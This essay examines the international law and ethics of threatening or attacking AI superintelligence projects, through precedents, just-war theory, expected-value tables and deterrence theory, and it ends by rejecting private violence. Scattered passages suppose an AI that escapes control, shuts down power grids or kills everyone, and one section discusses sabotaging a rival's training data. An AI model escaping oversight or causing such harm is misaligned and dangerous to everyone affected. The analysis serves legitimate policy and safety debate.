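Under present international law, attacking another country's AI project would usually be illegal, and so would threatening to. The main rule, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, bans "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Most governments reject the argument, made by a few lawyers, that a brief raid is allowed because it leaves a country's territory and independence intact. That reading would permit almost any raid.

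The Charter has two main exceptions to its ban on force. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Security Council immediately and use only necessary and proportionate force. Under Chapter VII, the Council itself can authorise force against a threat to the peace, even if nobody has attacked anyone.

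The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, said in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening to use force is illegal whenever using it would be illegal. A state may therefore announce that it will fight back if invaded, but it may not threaten force to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". The opinion doesn't bind governments, but none of those that addressed the court claimed a right to threaten illegal force.

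A warning that a country must stop developing AI or lose its data centres looks much like the kind of threat the court ruled out. A government that threatened to carry out Yudkowsky's air strikes or the military steps of MAIM would break the law even if it never attacked, unless the attack itself would be lawful. The law therefore conflicts with deterrence, which depends on clear warnings. If the threat were nuclear, more specific rules might apply, but *‘All Options Are on the Table’* (Cormier and Hood, 2026) finds these piecemeal and full of uncertainties.

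### Striking first

In 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that it had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lawyers who think a state may defend itself before it is attacked usually start from this standard.

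Lawyers disagree about whether that right survived the Charter. On the strict view, the phrase "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 means a state must wait until an attack has at least begun. Others emphasise the word "inherent", which suggests a right older than the Charter. The book chapter *Charter of the United Nations 1945* uses the drafting records to argue that governments meant Article 51 to protect this older right. Many governments now accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a danger that is still growing.

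They also disagree about what "imminent" means. Webster's test is about how soon the attack will come. In response to terrorism, some American and British officials developed a "last window of opportunity" reading, in which imminence depends on whether the victim will have another chance to stop the attack. A state could then strike weeks before an attack if waiting another day would leave it defenceless. Defenders of this reading generally still require strong evidence that the attack is coming.

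Suppose one superintelligence project will finish in a month and another in five years, and nobody could stop either machine once it was complete.

| Legal basis | One month away | Five years away |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51, read strictly | No, because nobody has attacked | No, for the same reason |
| The *Caroline* standard | Probably not, because a month leaves time to deliberate | No |
| Last window of opportunity | Possibly, if the machine's owner is about to use it to attack | Usually not, because there will be later chances |
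| Security Council authorisation | Yes, if the Council agrees | Yes, if the Council agrees |

The last-window reading can produce odd results because it measures the time left for defence instead of the time left before the harm. If the five-year project moves next week into a mountain that no bomb can reach, the window closes next week, so a state could claim self-defence years before the machine exists. The requirement that an attack really is coming keeps this reading from justifying almost any preventive war.

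A state that fears domination would have trouble meeting that requirement. It would have to show that its rival intends to attack with the finished machine, and the rival's growing power doesn't prove that intent. A shift in power can make war rational in Powell's model without giving any state a legal right to start one.

### Accidents and armed attacks

A state that fears extinction faces a harder problem, because the builders of an uncontrollable machine don't intend to attack anyone. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe, but no government called it an attack.

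An armed attack may not always require intent. The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports a majority view among its experts that even unintended damage could amount to an armed attack if it was severe enough. One of its examples is a spying operation that unexpectedly does great harm to another state's systems. If an escaped AI began shutting down foreign power grids, the affected states could make a similar argument, though they would also have to show that a state was responsible. But training a machine at home isn't an operation against another country, so the argument is strongest after the machine has escaped, when bombing its data centre may no longer help.

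International law has a separate plea of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise illegal act against a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil before more reached the coast. The ship was Liberian and lay outside British waters, yet no government protested. This is the closest legal precedent for bombing something to limit an accident, but the target was an abandoned wreck at sea. Necessity can't excuse an act that seriously damages another state's essential interests, or one that breaks the most basic rules, which include the ban on aggression. An air strike on a foreign data centre would probably fail both tests.

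In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the opinion discussed above, the International Court of Justice said it could not decide whether nuclear weapons would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this passage, and the president's casting vote carried it. The passage is about which weapons a state may use once it has a right to defend itself, and it doesn't create that right, even though a superintelligence might threaten the survival of every state.

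### Osirak and Iran

Israel called its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor self-defence, and used what amounts to a last-window argument. It said it had to strike before the reactor started, because bombing it later would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council (1981) strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and called on Israel not to carry out or threaten such attacks in future. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for the resolution.

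This is the strongest precedent against an attack on an AI project, because the Council unanimously rejected a preventive strike on a possible source of weapons. But it doesn't settle the question of imminence, because the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her country's judgement rested only on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. The Council also imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced little penalty for breaking the rule.

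The legal arguments over Iran were similar. In June 2025 Israel called Iran's nuclear and missile programmes an imminent threat to its existence, and the United States told the Security Council that its strikes were collective self-defence. Defenders of the strikes added that Israel and Iran had been fighting since 2024, so Israel didn't need to show that a new attack was coming. Critics replied that Iran had no bomb, and that American intelligence agencies had not concluded that Iran had decided to build one. They also argued that force has to be necessary and proportionate even in a continuing conflict.

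Before the February 2026 attack, President Trump claimed that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. This argument has the same weakness, because a country can rebuild an enrichment plant without being about to attack anyone. The 2026 campaign is also harder to defend as a proportionate response to a nuclear danger, since it concentrated on targets outside the nuclear programme.

States' actions can gradually change international law if other states accept them as lawful. These wars may therefore have weakened the rule against preventive attack. But in 2025 both attackers claimed self-defence, and Israel called the threat imminent. Neither openly claimed a general right to use force against a danger that might appear years later.

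### Testing MIRI's claim

Scher and colleagues base Article XII of their draft treaty on Article 51 and argue that the scale and speed of the danger may require "pre-emptive actions". This is a reasonable argument for changing the law, since a rule that makes states wait for the first attack is useless if that attack could kill everyone. But it is a weak description of existing law. Article XII would let a member act as soon as it had credible evidence that somebody "imminently intends to conduct activities" aimed at superintelligence. "Imminently" here refers to the start of the work, not the start of an attack, so the one-month project and the five-year project would both qualify.

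The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite don't show that international law would allow such an attack. Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 show only that states have used force. The paper also cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but that chapter gives power to the Security Council, not to any state that feels threatened.

The draft has a better legal basis when the target has joined the treaty, because a state can consent to foreign force on its own territory. States have sometimes consented in advance, as African Union members did when they gave the organisation a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. A government that broke the AI treaty would probably try to withdraw its consent before an attack, and lawyers disagree about whether its earlier promise would still be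 binding.

Without the Security Council's approval, the treaty could not authorise force against a state that never joined. A treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives UN members' Charter obligations priority over their other agreements. If the treaty's members bombed a state outside it, that would be an armed attack, and Article 51 would give that state, and any allies it asked for help, a right to fight back.

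Scher and colleagues would still allow attacks on states that leave the treaty, and cite Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and North Korea, as a UN member, was still bound by the Council's decisions. The example shows that the Council can act against a state outside a treaty, but not that the treaty's members can do so by themselves.

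### What governments could lawfully do

The Security Council could avoid most of these problems. It only needs to find a "threat to the peace", which doesn't have to be intentional. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though it didn't authorise force. The Council could require every country to stop work on superintelligence and impose sanctions on those that refused. It could also authorise force, even against a project five years from completion, if it thought peaceful measures had failed or would be inadequate.

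Such a resolution needs nine votes, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France can veto it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain from some decisions on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. The United States and China could therefore each block action against their own projects, and the Council could act against a smaller country only if both allowed it.

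Even without the Council, governments can usually refuse to sell chips or issue visas, unless they have promised otherwise in a treaty. They could also argue that other states already have a duty to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though nobody knows how large the risk is. It derives this duty from the right to life, which requires governments to protect people from threats as well as to avoid killing them, and from the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible.

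This argument would let critics challenge a government long before its companies built anything dangerous. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact legal content. The main treaty on the right to life is also of limited use here, because China has signed but not ratified it, and the United States denies that it applies outside American territory. Even if the duty exists, it requires a government to regulate AI developers under its own control, but doesn't permit other governments to bomb them. A war between nuclear powers could also do irreversible harm, so the precautionary principle gives at least as much reason to avoid such a war as to start one.

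### Sabotage

The legality of cyber sabotage depends mainly on its effects. International law has no general ban on spying, the first step in MAIM. Secretly spoiling a rival's training data would probably not count as force if it damaged nothing physical, though it might still be illegal interference in the rival's affairs. Wrecking a cooling system or power plant by hacking probably would count as force. The Tallinn Manual classifies Stuxnet, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, as a use of force, but reports disagreement among its experts about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack.

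A state can sometimes respond to another's illegal conduct with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be illegal but doesn't involve force. If a treaty member secretly trained a banned model, the other members might lawfully corrupt the training data to make that state comply. Against a state outside the treaty, they would first have to show that it had broken some other duty, perhaps the one Druzin and colleagues propose. They would also have to show that they were entitled to respond, since normally only an injured state may do so.

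### Data centres in wartime

Once a war has started, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. The lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A centre that runs a targeting system qualifies. Having once trained a model that the armed forces now run elsewhere isn't enough.

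This test is easier to meet for a state that fears domination than for one that fears extinction. A project training a system for the enemy's armed forces may well be a military target. But a company about to lose control of its machine contributes nothing to its country's war effort, however dangerous the machine, so its data centre could remain a civilian building, which is illegal to attack.

If there is doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian. Buzatu says an attacker must do everything feasible to check a target before striking. Iran therefore cannot defend its strike on the Bahrain centre by saying it wanted to find out what the centre did for the enemy. According to Lawfare, Iran also argued that the American armed forces used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that the Iranian strikes were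 probably war crimes, but that there is too little information to decide whether American and Israeli strikes on Tehran were also war crimes.

Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, so the attacker needn't count damage to its civilian servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count that damage, and must use a more precise method, such as a cyberattack, if one is feasible. On either view, the attacker must call off the attack if the harm to people and property nearby would be excessive. The law of war is stricter here than MIRI's draft, because it forbids excessive harm to civilians even when the mission can't succeed without it.

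## Could threatening or using force against AI developers be morally justified?

An illegal attack could still be morally right. Philosophers usually judge such attacks by the tests of just-war theory, a long tradition of argument about when states may fight. A war must have a just cause, be ordered by a proper authority, be a last resort, have a reasonable prospect of success, and do harm proportionate to the good it achieves. The philosopher John Lango applies most of these tests to preventive action against weapons of mass destruction and notes that people disagree about what each one requires.

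### The case for acting early

Suppose a company is training a machine that has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. The company is risking the lives of eight billion people, almost none of whom agreed to it. If the machine did kill everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. And if the finished machine could defeat any attempt to stop it, people could defend themselves only before it was finished, while it still looked harmless.

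McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, describes one person in a similar predicament. You have an illness that will paralyse you in about a week. An enemy says he will kill you once you are helpless, and you find a detailed plan in his diary. The police think you are delusional, and you can't run away because only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks you may kill the enemy now, although no attack is imminent.

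He suggests that many people would accept a preventive war if there were compelling evidence of a future unjust attack, if defence would be impossible or much harder later, and if peaceful means had failed. Superintelligence fits the timing condition better than almost any military threat, but it fits the evidence condition badly. The patient has read his enemy's plan, whereas nobody knows what a machine that doesn't exist yet would do.

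Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Yudkowsky went further in his *TIME* article and ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. The comparison with nuclear safety is a good argument for strict regulation. But a government that makes its own reactors safer doesn't kill anyone or risk a war, and the comparison doesn't show that bombs would reduce the danger from AI.

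### Is there a just cause?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel met this standard in 1967. He rejected preventive wars against a rival that is merely growing stronger, because the attacker would be killing soldiers who, in a phrase McMahan quotes, were "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities".

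A superintelligence project close to completion might meet Walzer's condition that waiting would greatly increase the risk, but it would fail his condition that the other side intends harm if its developers hoped to cure diseases. A government that planned to use the machine to conquer its neighbours would come much closer to meeting both. Walzer's standard therefore supports using force to prevent domination more readily than to prevent extinction, even though extinction is worse.

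Walzer also argued that a community facing a "supreme emergency" may break even the rule against attacking civilians. The danger has to be imminent and exceptionally terrible. His main example was the threat of a Nazi victory early in the Second World War. Extinction would be terrible enough, but a project five years from completion isn't an imminent danger.

The philosopher David Luban worries more about what would happen if every state followed the same rule. In a 2004 article, parts of which appeared in Russian as Luban (2016), he argues that a general permission for preventive war would make war too common. Many states have a rival whose growing strength frightens them. If one state may attack for that reason, its rival has a reason to attack sooner, and a government that just wants a war has an excuse.

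He allows a narrow exception for "rogue states", whose ideology and record of violence make their growing power especially dangerous. The exception excludes threats whose gravity is unrelated to the target's deliberate actions, because covering them would permit too many wars. An AI accident is a borderline case, because developers deliberately train the machine but don't mean it to hurt anyone. If unintended danger were enough to justify force, a state could justifiably bomb a neighbour's virus laboratory, or perhaps its coal plants.

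A defender of force could limit the rule to dangers that threaten all of humanity. That would exclude the coal plants, but a government looking for an excuse would only have to claim that its rival's data centre might end the world. The claim would be very hard to disprove, so the limit would work only if somebody other than the attacker judged the evidence.

McMahan doubts that an attack already in progress has the special moral importance many people give it. All defence aims to prevent future harm, since nobody can prevent past injuries, and an attack in progress mainly provides good evidence that more harm is coming. He writes that an "intentionometer", an instrument that could read intentions without error, would profoundly change the ethics of preventive defence. Randall Dipert similarly argues that a few preventive wars could be moral, and attributes most people's objections to the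 limits of what an attacker can know.

An intentionometer, a hypothetical device that detects people's intentions, would show whether a rival plans to attack, but AI developers who mean no harm could pass its test and still build a machine that kills everyone.

Breaking an agreement could make force easier to justify. McMahan argues that a state can become a legitimate target if it commits a wrong that also makes a later unjust attack more likely, even when the wrong alone would not justify war. He gives the hypothetical example of Iraq keeping weapons of mass destruction in breach of its 1991 ceasefire terms. A secret training run by a member of MIRI's proposed treaty would be similar, because it would break a promise and increase the danger the promise was meant to limit. No such treaty exists today, so a company that trains a larger model isn't breaking one.

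### Are sincere developers legitimate targets?

McMahan's *The conditions of liability to preventive attack* distinguishes two ways to justify killing someone. A person is liable to attack if, through his own conduct, he has lost his right not to be attacked, so that killing him doesn't wrong him. Someone who isn't liable keeps that right, and an attacker may override it only to prevent a greater evil. An attack that kills such people as a side effect must save more people than it kills, and one that kills them as a means must save substantially more.

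This second justification is hard to use for a preventive war, because the deaths are nearly certain and the benefits are speculative. McMahan thinks the war would have to prevent harms "near-apocalyptic in magnitude." Extinction would meet that standard, so even this demanding account doesn't rule out every strike on an AI project.

Developers could be liable even if they have good intentions. McMahan imagines a woman driving carefully to the cinema in a well-maintained car when a freak event sends it towards a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian is morally permitted to kill her if that is the only way to save himself. She isn't to blame, but she chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk to others, and either she or the pedestrian has to die. McMahan acknowledges that not everyone agrees.

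AI developers accept a much larger risk than the driver does. Scher and colleagues report that Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Someone who believes this and keeps building can't claim to be unaware of the danger. But unlike the driver, who only wanted to see a film, he may expect the machine to save millions of lives, or expect a less careful company to build it if he stops.

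On McMahan's account, that expectation would make him less blameworthy, but it would protect him from liability only if it were correct. McMahan distinguishes what the evidence seems to justify from what the facts justify, and holds that only justification by the facts removes liability. If two laboratories had equally careful and well-meaning staff, but one was about to build a killer machine and the other a harmless one, only the first laboratory's staff could be liable, even if nobody could tell the two apart. An attacker who bombed ten projects, each with a 10 percent chance of producing a killer machine, would on average bomb nine whose staff were not liable in this way.

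One could answer that exposing everyone to a 10 percent risk is enough to make a person liable, even if the machine would have turned out harmless. McMahan says that someone who seriously considers murder, and so raises the victim's risk of death to 10 percent, may be liable before he has decided. But considering murder is already blameworthy, so to apply this to developers, one would have to show that building the machine is reckless, given what they know and what would happen if they stopped.

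Companies may also seem more dangerous than they are. McMahan describes an actor, hired as a treat for a fan of horror films, who pretends to be a killer so convincingly that the fan shoots him. The actor was responsible for the fan's mistake, but McMahan finds it hard to believe that the actor became liable to death just by frightening someone. Likewise, a company that exaggerates its progress to attract investors would share the blame if a rival believed it, but its engineers would not deserve to die for the exaggeration.

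### Staff and bystanders

Even if some developers are liable to attack, most people in or near a data centre are not. McMahan argues that soldiers at their base can be liable to a preventive attack if they chose to join, their government will order them into an unjust war, and they would obey. Engineers also chose their jobs, but unlike soldiers they can resign without going to prison, so an attacker has less reason to assume that they would finish a project they had come to think was deadly. Cleaners and electricians, like cooks in a barracks, contribute little to the danger. A safety researcher whose work makes the machine less dangerous has a strong claim not to be liable.

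McMahan compares killing people who aren't liable with stealing insulin to save a stranger in a diabetic coma. The theft is right, but the thief still owes the owner compensation. A state that justifiably destroyed a data centre would likewise owe something to the families of the cleaners it killed and to the hospital whose records it erased.

Fear of superintelligence does not justify threatening or attacking AI developers. Defensive violence is usually held to require an imminent threat, no peaceful alternative, and a reasonable chance of preventing the harm. Experts disagree about whether superintelligent machines would eliminate humanity, and people who fear that outcome can still pursue regulation, treaties, litigation, and protest. An attack would also be unlikely to prevent it, because other developers could continue the work. Even an attack on a building believed to be empty could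 kill someone.

McMahan's best real example of justified prevention is Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. The raid killed eleven people, but he thought it a good example partly because he believed it had harmed nobody. He also relied on the view that Iraq wanted the reactor for bombs, which Iraqi sources have since put in doubt. These facts show how easily a careful philosopher or a government can misjudge whether a case satisfies McMahan's principles, though they don't refute the principles themselves.

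### Who should decide?

*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) proposes a system to stop states from being the only judges of their own fears. A state that wanted to attack would have to make a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the UN Security Council. After the attack, an impartial body would check whether the state had told the truth and used proportionate force. Depending on the findings, either the attackers or the states that had opposed them could face penalties. Powerful states could set money aside before the attack to ensure that they paid.

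If the Security Council blocked the plan, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. Banta (2018) criticizes this approach but counts it among the most sophisticated of its kind.

MIRI's draft treaty provides for a review only after an attack. Adding a hearing beforehand, as Buchanan and Keohane propose, would clearly improve it. But a hearing would also make the planned attack difficult to keep secret, and a developer who learned of it could move its chips.

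Reviewers would find it harder to judge an attack on an AI project than one aimed at ordinary weapons. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, inspectors could search the country and find that the alleged weapons of mass destruction weren't there. If a state destroys a half-trained model, reviewers can check how many chips the project had and what its managers planned, but they can't observe whether the finished machine would have killed anyone. The penalties for wrongly opposing an attack have a worse flaw, because if the opponents are wrong about extinction, nobody will be alive to punish them.

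A coalition of democracies would also be a poor judge of whether an attack on China was justified. Its members might want to stop a Chinese machine because they fear domination, but cite the risk of extinction instead. A fairer panel would include states allied with neither China nor the United States and apply the same limits to American projects.

### Last resort and success

Force can count as a last resort even if a state hasn't tried every conceivable alternative, but the state must have taken the reasonable ones seriously. For a state that fears extinction, these include stopping its own dangerous work, offering inspections, sharing its evidence, and using chip controls and sanctions. Since the United States and China only agreed to start a dialogue in September 2026, neither could plausibly say today that talking has failed.

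A sudden discovery could leave fewer alternatives to force, because sanctions would not work in time to stop a machine that will be ready next week. But a government that had spent years in the AI race would bear some responsibility for the emergency, which should weaken its claim that it had no choice.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, explains why just-war theorists also require a reasonable prospect of success. War ruins innocent lives, so starting one with little hope of achieving anything is wrong as well as foolish. He adds that belligerents have always overestimated their chances, and that success can mean very different things. He also discusses another principle, that states shouldn't use limited strikes when these are likely to grow into open war.

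Renic's point about defining success concerns the use of AI to advise leaders on war, but it is also relevant to attacks on AI projects. For a state that fears extinction, delaying a project by a year succeeds only if people use the year to make the machine safe or agree not to build it; otherwise, the state has killed people to postpone the danger.

### Counting expected lives

A hypothetical example shows how proportionality might work. If a strike lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an average of 80 million of the 8 billion people alive. But if it also added a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war that would kill 5 billion, it would kill an average of 100 million people and so do more harm than good.

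Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result:

| Invented case | Change in extinction risk | Added risk of nuclear war | Expected lives saved minus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | −1 point | 2% | −20 million |
| Target can't retaliate much | −1 point | 0.5% | +55 million |
| Strike ends the only project | −5 points | 2% | +300 million |
| Strike mostly causes delay | −0.2 points | 2% | −84 million |
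| Target is a nuclear superpower | −1 point | 10% | −420 million |
| Survivors race less carefully | +1 point | 2% | −180 million |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs. If a person accepts the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100, a strike could reduce the risk by at most 0.38 percentage points. That would save about 30 million expected lives, fewer than the expected deaths from a 2 percent risk of nuclear war. A person who puts extinction at 50 percent and thinks a strike would halve it would expect to save 2 billion. These two people could disagree about whether to bomb even if they agreed completely about the ethics.

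Delay has some value even if it doesn't make the machine any safer. If a 10 percent chance of extinction arrives a year later, people gain an expected 800 million years of life in total, equivalent to about 20 million lives at roughly 40 remaining years each. Delay also postpones whatever good a safe machine would do. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and the machine has a 90 percent chance of being safe, a year's delay would lead to over 5 million more deaths on average.

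Simple addition also leaves out the moral difference between killing people and failing to save them. If each death that a strike causes counts as much as two deaths it prevents, the strike in the starting example has to save 200 million expected lives, by lowering the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points. An attacker who foresees nuclear retaliation has to count its victims, even though the enemy's leaders would share responsibility for their deaths. Most of those victims never consented to the risk of war or to the risk from the machine.

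Fear of domination makes the test harder to pass. Suppose a strike with the same 2 percent risk of nuclear war lowers the chance of a rival dominating a country of 1.4 billion people by ten points. On average, the strike would spare 140 million people from domination and kill 100 million. These numbers alone would justify it only if domination were more than 70 percent as bad as death. Most people under occupation choose to go on living, which suggests that few of them would think it that bad, though rule by a government that planned mass murder would be different.

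### Future people and tiny probabilities

The calculation changes greatly if it includes people who haven't been born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and humanity might then last for a very long time.

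Suppose humanity could have 10¹⁶ future members, a figure Bostrom used in 2013. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point then saves an expected 10¹⁴ lives. If a nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of leaving survivors who never recover, a 2 percent chance of that war means an expected loss of only 2 × 10¹² future lives. The strike that failed in the starting example now appears to save 50 times as many expected lives as it loses.

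This result depends on a disputed view about population. Some philosophers think we have no duty to bring people into existence, and that someone who is never born loses nothing. On that view, extinction is terrible mainly because of what it does to people who are alive. Others think the loss of everything people might have achieved would be enormously bad in itself. But they can still doubt that the interests of people who may never exist outweigh the rights of a cleaner in a data centre.

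Huge numbers also make tiny probabilities decisive. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million expected lives, as many as the nuclear war in the starting example would kill. A government could justify nearly any attack by claiming such a tiny effect. But nobody could know that a strike would lower the risk, because it could just as easily raise it by making the next developer more secretive and careless, and that uncertainty matters more when so many lives are at stake.

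Some philosophers respond by ignoring probabilities below a certain level. That wouldn't defeat the argument about superintelligence, since many researchers put the overall risk at 5 or 10 percent, and people wouldn't ignore a risk that large when boarding a plane. But a large overall risk doesn't mean that one strike would reduce it by much.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

A threat might save lives even if carrying it out would be wrong. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Claire Finkelstein gives the example of a commander who may threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation that he would not ordinarily be allowed to inflict. But a bluff may fail, so the commander may have to mean the threat. David Lewis calls this the paradox of deterrence: it seems right to intend to retaliate if that is the best way to prevent harm, yet wrong to retaliate once prevention has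 failed.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against millions of innocent people. The intention would very likely prevent the attack, and the threatened harm is no greater than the harm prevented. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

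Most people accept that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. Someone who plans a murder and gives up only because the victim dies first is hardly better than a murderer. Kavka argues that deterrence is an exception because the intention itself changes what the enemy does, and if deterrence succeeds, nobody acts on the intention. He thinks forming the intention can be right when the stakes are enormous and the risk of having to act is small.

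He also concludes that a rational and good leader may be unable to form the intention, because she knows she would have decisive reasons not to act on it. He argues that she might therefore do right by making herself worse, for example by coming to value revenge above innocent lives. She could also hand control to somebody vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Any of these would be dangerous if the alarm were false.

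McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence, but he agrees that a wrongful intention isn't what makes it wrong. The best argument against threatening AI developers is probably that someone might have to carry out the threat.

The starting example can show how much that chance matters. Suppose a threat persuades the developer to stop with probability *p*, and that this does as much good as a strike with no risk of war. If the developer refuses, the state attacks. In millions of expected lives, the threat is worth

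80*p* − 20(1 − *p*)

This is positive if *p* is greater than 20 percent, so the threat could be justified even though the strike isn't. If the target is a nuclear superpower and a strike adds a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, the 20 becomes 420 and the threat has to work more than 84 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that making the threat does no harm by itself. Kissinger, in *The Rules on Preventive Force*, warns that threatening a first strike against an established nuclear power could tempt it to strike first if it thinks its weapons are vulnerable. This is a reason to be much more cautious about threatening the United States or China than about threatening a small country.

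Threats against AI projects also differ from Kavka's case because a strike on an unfinished machine might still prevent the disaster, while nuclear retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack. The paradox arises only if carrying out the strike would be wrong, for instance because it might start a nuclear war. In that case, Kavka's defence requires the threat to be very likely to work, and the earlier estimates for MAIM give little reason to think it would be.

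Some agreements may avoid the problem. MIRI's draft allows members to attack but doesn't oblige them to, so a government could sign it without deciding whether it would attack. That uncertainty might still deter a developer, but it could also lead one to mistake a real threat for a bluff.

### Why the argument does not license private violence

Someone who accepts the case for lawful enforcement may wonder why he shouldn't burn down a laboratory himself if governments refuse to act, since McMahan's paralysed patient also acts after the police have failed him. But the patient knows who means to kill him, and killing that person will save his life. A person who attacks an AI executive has no comparable evidence that the executive's company will cause extinction, and the company can appoint a successor the next day. The attack would harm people and almost certainly fail to remove the danger.

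McMahan notes that domestic law forbids individuals to use preventive force partly because police and courts are supposed to make it unnecessary, and partly because a potential attacker may change his mind. Both reasons apply to AI developers, since governments can still regulate them, engineers can resign, and companies can agree to stop. The law hasn't broken down just because a government refuses to adopt one person's preferred policy.

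Luban's worry about general rules is even more serious when anyone can apply them. The United States has about 260 million adults. If one in a million sincerely but wrongly decided that killing somebody would save the world, there would be about 260 attackers. They would have many different targets, since people convinced that a vaccine or a power plant will cause mass death could use the same excuse.

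Lawful enforcement also differs from private violence in how it treats the company. An inspector can demand records, a judge can hear the company's defence, and officials can disconnect chips without hurting anyone. The company knows what it must do to comply and can expect the state to stop once it has. An arsonist can't give the company that assurance, because he has no power to stop other people from attacking it afterwards. He would also make the necessary laws harder to pass and enforce, because developers would hide their work and governments would become suspicious of the people who warn about it.
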